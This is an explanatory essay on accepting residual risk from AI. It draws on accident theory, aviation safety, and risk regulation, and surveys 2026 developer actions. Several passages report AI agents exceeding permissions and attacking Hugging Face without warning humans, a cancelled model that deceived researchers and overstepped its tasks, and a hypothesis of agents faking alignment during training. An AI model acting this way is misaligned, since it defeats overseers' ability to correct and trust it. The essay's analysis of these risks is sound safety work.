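
The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal looked like a success for the high-reliability school, since no weapon had gone off by accident. Sagan searched the records for near misses and found many. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault caused the alarm to sound as the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An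 officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and that the military had often failed to learn from such events because admitting them was embarrassing.

Both readings still fit the same record, which contains near misses but no disaster. Critics have complained that this makes normal accident theory hard to refute. A long safe period doesn't count against the theory, since the accident may still be coming. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins also objected in 1999 that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to measure them. Not every disaster counts in the theory's favour, either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow blamed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on serious management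 failures, and didn't consider them inevitable.

Perrow made one numerical forecast, in 1981. He expected about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, or one for every 25 years of reactor operation. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a near accident. In the terms used for AI models, his theory is a positive-rate claim, and it becomes a floor claim only if nobody can loosen a system's coupling or reduce its complexity.

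### How flying became safer

Airlines provide the best evidence that people can keep reducing a rate that never reaches zero. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024), gives figures that Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated for the world's airlines:

| Years | Passenger's risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
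| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of air travel fell 39-fold in about half a century, although nobody ever proved that an airliner couldn't crash. The risk is still falling by about 7% a year, even though Barnett remarks that people might expect "some irreducible risk level".

The latest official figures are mixed. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reported in July 2026 that scheduled flights in 2025 had 2.2 accidents and 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. A year earlier, ICAO (2025) had reported a rise in the accident rate, from 1.87 per million in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. With so few fatal accidents, year-to-year changes may be mostly chance, so longer averages are more informative. IATA (2026),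 the airlines' trade association, reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016. It uses a different definition from ICAO's and counted eight fatal accidents in 2025.

Much of the improvement came from finding out why aircraft crashed and then changing the design. Crews used to fly working aircraft into mountains because they didn't know exactly where they were. From the 1980s, manufacturers added electronic navigation displays and, later, systems that warn of nearby terrain. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that the generation of jets with these systems had an 87% lower rate of fatal accidents of this kind than the generation before. The next generation added computers that stop pilots from pushing an aircraft beyond its limits, and its rate of fatal accidents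 from loss of control was 91% lower than the previous generation's.

These comparisons partly reflect better training and regulation, because the older jets flew mostly in earlier decades. The two newest generations both still fly, and over the past ten years they had 0.14 and 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, but different airlines may operate them. Airbus also has an interest in the result, and its figures omit the crash that killed 260 people because investigators haven't yet classified the cause.

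The other main change was that airlines began to learn from events in which nobody died. In the late 1990s, the American regulator, the FAA, set up programmes that let pilots, mechanics and controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how pilots reported that the terrain warning system sometimes gave false alarms and that they were starting to ignore it. Analysts combined these reports with data from many airlines, worked out what triggered the false alarms, and reduced them. In another case, a crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway by mistake. The investigation found that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the airport could fix the problem before another crew made the same mistake.

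The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits a safety programme it runs jointly with industry, along with new aircraft and regulations, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. The rest of the world investigates accidents less thoroughly. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the accident reports that international rules required for 2019–2023.

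Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades and reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved.

### When departures from the rules become routine

People can learn from near misses only if they recognise them as warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how they can stop doing so. Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were meant to keep hot gas away from the joints, and the design didn't allow for any damage to them. After an early flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a seal. They analysed the damage, judged that enough safety margin remained, and approved further flights. Each safe return made the next case of erosion look more acceptable. In January 1986, after an unusually cold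 night, a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. The people involved mostly followed their organisation's procedures, and the standard itself had shifted. Their confidence also rested on little data. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and by the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster are consistent with a risk as high as about 12% per flight.

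In Vaughan's phrase, "deviance" refers to the organisation's behaviour, not a model's, and either can occur without the other. Staff can respond properly to a model that misbehaves, or grow used to an error that isn't misbehaviour. The combination is dangerous because if an agent exceeds its permissions 100 times without doing damage, its operators may stop treating this as a reason to halt it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face and didn't stop the work. That fits Vaughan's pattern, but people can also miss a warning because they are busy or don't understand it.

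### What carries over to learned systems

Several researchers have applied these theories to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises Maas's (2018) argument that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents, because they are complex and opaque, interact quickly, and are built by developers who have goals besides safety and are racing each other. The attack on Hugging Face fits this account well. Agents working on separate tests became coupled through a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned, and hundreds of them joined in.

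Perrow's theory also suggests a remedy, which is to keep agents apart and make them wait for approval before actions that are hard to reverse. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) warns that decentralising a system makes it more complex, even as it loosens the coupling. If a company divides one agent's job among ten, a fault in one needn't stop the others, but 45 pairs of agents could interact in unexpected ways.

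Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in such organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, but nobody knows a large neural network that well. An engineer can say what a relief valve is for, test it alone and replace it with a better one. A network's weights don't have separate purposes like this, so engineers can't test or replace them one by one. Safety engineering applies more easily to what surrounds the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how engineers look for hazards, the states of a system that can lead to harm, and then either redesign the system to remove them or add controls that return it to normal. An agent that holds the password to a live customer database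 is a hazard in this sense, and its operator can take the password away without understanding the network.

Copies of a model can also fail together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) gives an example from ordinary software. In 2007, eight F-22 fighter jets lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line, because all eight had the same fault. If 1,000 hospitals use different programs, each of which fails independently on one day in 1,000, an average of one hospital has a failure each day, and more than eight almost never fail on the same day. If the hospitals all use copies of one model, and a particular date triggers its fault, all 1,000 may fail on the same day. No hospital could then help its neighbours, even if the average number of failures were the same.

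This applies to systematic faults, not to errors that vary randomly from run to run. Developers can, however, correct all copies at once. By contrast, the newest generation of jets entered service in 1988 and still made only 59% of flights in 2025.

The aviation industry could learn from crashes because each one left the rest of the industry intact. People could not learn this way from an AI failure large enough to prevent them from correcting the next model, so they would have to learn from smaller failures and near misses. Pilots report their near misses partly because they want to survive the next flight. METR found no evidence that any of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to warn a human. Developers therefore can't rely on agents to report on themselves and need independent records of what the agents did.

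## What follows for accepting the risk that remains

Engineers call the risk that remains after all chosen precautions the *residual risk*. Every airline, hospital and power company operates with some, and AI developers expect to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Even if large learned systems must keep some tendency to misbehave, it doesn't follow that society has to accept it.

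### From "unavoidable" to "acceptable"

That step fails because the risk is unavoidable only if somebody builds and runs the system. Suppose a hospital handles 100,000 prescriptions a year and can organise the work in three ways:

| Arrangement | Dangerous errors a year |
|---|---|
| Doctors write the prescriptions | 50 |
| An AI agent writes them | 20 |
| The agent drafts them and a doctor approves each one | 5 |

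Perhaps no amount of training could bring the agent's own errors below 20. The hospital still doesn't have to accept 20 errors, because it can have a doctor approve the drafts. It could also use the agent only for repeat prescriptions, or wait a year for a better one. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued more generally in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks, and that each option has risks and benefits. If nobody can remove the risk from one option, that may be a reason to choose another.

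A system can be worth using without a guarantee, as the same table shows. Doctors don't come with a guarantee either, and a hospital that rejected the agent for lacking one would have 50 errors a year instead of five. Failing to build a technology can also lead to deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

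The hospital's choice is fairly easy because the same patients bear the risk and receive the benefit. A company that trains a very capable model may endanger people who will never use it and had no say in the decision. Those people have good reason to compare building the model with not building it at all, even if the company thinks its competitors leave it no choice but to build.

### How risk adds up

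A risk that seems acceptable for one year may not be acceptable for a century. Write $p_t$ for the chance of a catastrophe in year $t$ if none has happened before. The chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ years is then

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

A steady risk of 0.1% a year gives $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5% over a century. A risk that starts at 1% is ten times as high in the first year, but its total depends on how fast it falls:

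| Yearly risk | Total after 10 years | After 100 years | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, never falling | 1.0% | 9.5% | approaches 100% |
| 1%, halving every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1%, falling by 7% a year | 7.1% | 13% | 13% |

The halving risk adds almost nothing to its total after the first decade, and the steady risk's total overtakes it after about 20 years. But a falling risk may not fall fast enough. The last row uses the rate at which flying has been getting safer, which is excellent for an industry that can survive its accidents but would be poor for a risk that starts at 1% a year and could end civilisation.

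The floor claim matters most here. If the yearly risk can't fall below some fixed level above zero, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain over a long enough time. But the level greatly affects how long that takes. At one in a billion a year, the cumulative risk would take almost 700 million years to reach 50%.

Better training doesn't guarantee that the yearly risk falls. If developers halve the risk per use every year while people triple their use, the yearly risk grows by half each year, rising from 0.1% to about 0.8% after five years. A risk estimate for one model may also go out of date within months, because the models keep changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

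### How other fields judge residual risk

British law requires employers to reduce risks *as low as reasonably practicable*. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose each of 1,000 people who live near a chemical plant has a yearly chance of one in 50,000 of dying in an accident there, and a barrier would halve that chance. Over 30 years, the barrier would prevent an average of

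$$1{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times30=0.3\text{ deaths}.$$

If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £600,000. The company would have to build a barrier that cost £500,000, and probably one that cost £1 million, but not one that cost £50 million.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, added limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It generally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The upper limits rule out some risks however expensive it would be to reduce them.

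Aviation regulators derived their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from past experience. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically:

$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

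The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators prescribe how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test software, rather than asking for a failure probability. They demand more for software whose failure could cause a crash.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act applies the idea of residual risk to AI. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must identify known and foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be one that they judge "acceptable". The Act doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk, but it requires companies to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance, so a company can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

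The Act came into force in August 2024, and Article 9 was due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to delay Article 9 until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. General-purpose models aren't automatically high-risk under the Act, but developers of the most capable ones have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

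### Where the standards strain

All of these standards were made for harms that leave most of society intact. If an AI system had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, each person's yearly risk would be one in 1,000, which is ten times the British limit for the public. But that limit is based on each person's average risk, so it is the same whether deaths are scattered or everyone dies at once. The Health and Safety Executive suggested a separate limit of one in 5,000 a year for a single accident that kills 50 people or more. Nobody meant that limit to cover human extinction. If it tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion would be about one in 800 billion a year. By the rule of three, showing that a system met this limit from its record alone would take more than two trillion years without such an accident.

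Money is also a poor measure of irreversible harm. An operator can compare the cost of a barrier with 0.3 deaths because the plant's neighbours, the courts and the insurance industry will still exist after an accident, but nobody can pay compensation for extinction. Heavy-tailed harm creates a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, because the average loss may depend mostly on disasters that haven't happened yet.

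The other difficulty is that nobody knows how likely misbehavior is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

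Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at one in 100. If both are equally credible, the average is about 0.5%, which is 50 times the British limit of one in 10,000. A regulator would have to be about 99% sure that the second expert was wrong for the weighted average to meet the limit. The decision therefore depends on how much the regulator trusts the second expert, which the standards leave to judgement.

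Aviation's approach also requires engineers to list the ways an aircraft could fail catastrophically before they set a limit for each. A century of accident reports helps them do this fairly well for a rudder. General-purpose agents don't meet this requirement. When an agent can use any program on a company's computers, the failure that matters may be missing from the list, as with the message board behind the attack on Hugging Face.

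### Halting until the problem is solved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, draws the strictest conclusion. In a statement Großmann quotes, it calls for all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

The argument for a halt is that people could resume if they later found that AI would have been safe, but might be unable to recover if they continued and it turned out to be uncontrollable. Carlsmith's problem of generalising without room for mistakes makes continuing riskier, because methods that work on weak models must also work on the first model strong enough to take control.

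A halt has costs, but arithmetic shows how large a risk would justify them. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Make the most generous assumption for speed, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths, so each year of delay costs 60 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people. Counting only those alive now, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

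$$\frac{60\text{ million}}{8.2\text{ billion}}\approx0.7\text{ percentage points}.$$

If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough. These figures support delay if the risk is several per cent and a year of research would remove a good part of it, but count against delay if the risk is already tiny or the year would achieve little.

Amodei argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he is right about competition, a halt in one country could raise the total risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

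Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, takes this problem seriously but draws a different conclusion in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland and colleagues would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

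If a halt is to last until the problem is solved, its length depends on what "solved" means. If it means a proof that no input will ever cause misbehaviour, the existing theorems and the size of the models suggest that the halt might never end. A supporter could accept this, since nothing guarantees that every technology can be made safe enough to use. If it means that the risk has fallen below an agreed level, the halt could end even if the models always keep some tendency to misbehave. If no level is stated, neither side can say when the halt should end.

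Stuart Russell, a proponent of Guaranteed Safe AI, has long argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of medicines and nuclear plants must. If they answer that nobody understands the system well enough to do so, he sees that as a reason to withhold permission, not to relax the standard. This requirement is less sweeping than a halt, because any design that meets the standard can go ahead. It also gives developers an incentive to look for designs that people can verify. But if no useful system can meet the standard, the requirement amounts to a halt.

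### Limiting what people use AI for

A risk that is too high for one use may be acceptable for another. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, think the technology practically cannot provide hard guarantees and want governments to regulate each use instead. They built DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies in the style of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. Unlike Damodaran, DBOT may give different valuations of the same company if someone asks twice on the same day. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within 7% of their average. If the valuations are normally distributed and average \$100 a share, about one in 20 will be below \$86 or above \$114.

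Dhar and Sedoc would trust the system much less if the 7% were 30%. They want operators and regulators to decide for each use how much variation is acceptable, and to require financial services to disclose it. A tool for designing houses could vary a lot, while one that gives mental health advice should not. For AI companions, they suggest checking users' ages, limiting the relationship and detecting users at risk.

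Their proposal has the advantage that an operator can measure variation without understanding the model. But variation captures only random error, so a system that always recommended its owner's products would pass. Dhar and Sedoc describe a similar problem, in which a new OpenAI model that flattered users less was also more pessimistic about financial markets. They assume nobody intended this. Regulators would therefore need to limit bias as well as variation.

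Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also prefer to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each. They regard AI as a technology like others, whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, and they reject the assumption that a "rogue" agent is inherently catastrophic. They expect extra investment in *control*, meaning safeguards that work even if a model misbehaves, to achieve more than the same investment in alignment.

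The attack on Hugging Face supports part of their case, since they argue that known control methods would have prevented it. They also point out that agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, which suggests that society will get warnings before a catastrophe. This is weaker evidence about later models, which may hide their traces better.

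Kapoor and Narayanan now think they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could improve in some fields, such as cybersecurity. They accept that control isn't a solved problem and will need more research as agents improve.

They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. Liability gives a company a reason to spend money on safety, but only up to the amount it could lose. Suppose a company worth \$500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing \$2 trillion in damage. The average loss to society is \$20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss is at most \$5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend \$10 billion to remove the risk, although society would gain. For the largest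 harms, governments would have to require precautions in advance.

### Making society more resilient

Großmann doubts that making models more reliable would be enough. He agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures can accumulate, spread when agents copy themselves or interact, and grow when competition rewards behaviour that conflicts with what people want. Even a perfectly obedient system can contribute to harm. For example, a small group of hackers might give up on an unfamiliar target, but an AI that explains the target's design and helps them read its logs could make the attack possible without doing anything its developers forbid.

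Another of his examples concerns public agencies. Anyone could always send an agency hundreds of comments or applications, but the work involved kept the numbers down. AI removes most of that work, so AI agents could overwhelm the agency even if each did exactly what its user asked. Training each agent to be more faithful to its user would not fix this.

Großmann therefore wants society to become more resilient. Developers and institutions would continuously watch the effects of AI instead of relying on a single certificate, and repeatedly reconsider which uses to restrict. Everyone who deploys an agent or supplies it with resources would remain identifiable and accountable. If agents flooded an agency, for instance, the agency could work directly with developers to limit the flow. He thinks waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come would delay measures people already need.

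This approach suits harms that arrive as many separate incidents, because people can notice the early ones and respond. It offers much less protection against a disaster that destroys the institutions meant to respond. Großmann answers a related objection by arguing that nobody can reliably identify catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes can combine in unexpected ways. This unpredictability is a good reason to prepare for more than one kind of disaster, but it also makes relying on repair more dangerous, because people may not learn that a harm is beyond repair until it occurs.

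### Good behaviour now and harder problems later

The level of residual risk that is acceptable in today's models may be a poor guide for the next generation. Hubinger, who considered most current models fairly well aligned in late 2025, argued that developers hadn't yet met the hardest parts of the problem because people could still read what a model had done and see whether it was wrong. Once systems are smarter than their overseers, their work may be too complex for people to judge, and developers would then lose the feedback they use to correct faults.

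Hubinger was most concerned about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Resources and influence help with almost any such task, so training may favour agents that seek them. An agent with long-term goals of its own would have reason to behave well during training so that training would not change them. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this route at 20–25%. He gave 10–15% to training that accidentally selects a harmful character from those a model can imitate, and 5–10% to pre-training alone. By late 2025 he had lowered his estimate for pre-training to 1–5%, because larger models trained only to predict text had not developed goals of their own. He saw no comparable evidence about training on long tasks, because developers had done little of it.

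One commenter replied to Hubinger that alignment is easier than people expected because society can fail at it many times and still recover, just as engineers build the next bridge differently after one falls. The commenter expected AI to improve too smoothly for any single new model to gain a decisive advantage. Hubinger agreed that the current level of effort was working for current models. The reply to the point about smooth progress was that progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another participant asked what units that gap is measured in, since exponential progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

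How dangerous the next model will be depends on whether its failures are still small enough to survive and visible enough to correct, not on the choice of scale. If they are, correcting each failure can help reduce the yearly risk, as happened in aviation. If developers can no longer see failures, the yearly risk may level off or rise even as the recorded failure rate keeps improving.

### What companies did in 2026

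In 2026, the two leading American developers made choices that show they have alternatives to accepting a risk. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. The company had expected it to be much better at working without human help. Cancelling the release protected customers from those faults, but not from risks that arise during development, where the most serious incidents of the year began.

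OpenAI addressed that gap in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The company wants developers to be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because models' new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

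By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at every stage. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. These safeguards are meant to limit the damage if a model misbehaves, so they don't depend on proof that training has worked.

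Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out a chain of claims about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose these phrases mean 2% and 60%. The chance that such a model exists and the safeguards would fail is then $0.02\times0.4=0.8\%$. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, the chance is 0.02%, which is 40 times lower. Comparing the report's conclusion with a numerical safety limit requires choosing such numbers.

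*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The listed limitations include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

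METR reviewed several of these assessments. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

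The reviewers had less information for the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

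Outside review helps only if the reviewers see the relevant evidence, and other people need the same evidence to check the reasoning. In METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement about much of the support for them. METR also notes that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

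At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for moving the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and of security for the model's weights, and was not responding to an incident.

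Amodei calls this a very substantial delay, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and colleagues estimated that it would postpone dangerous abilities by only two to three days, since smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues. A short delay can still reduce risk if the company uses it to fix a known weakness, such as poorly protected weights, but it will do little about a problem that takes years of research to solve.
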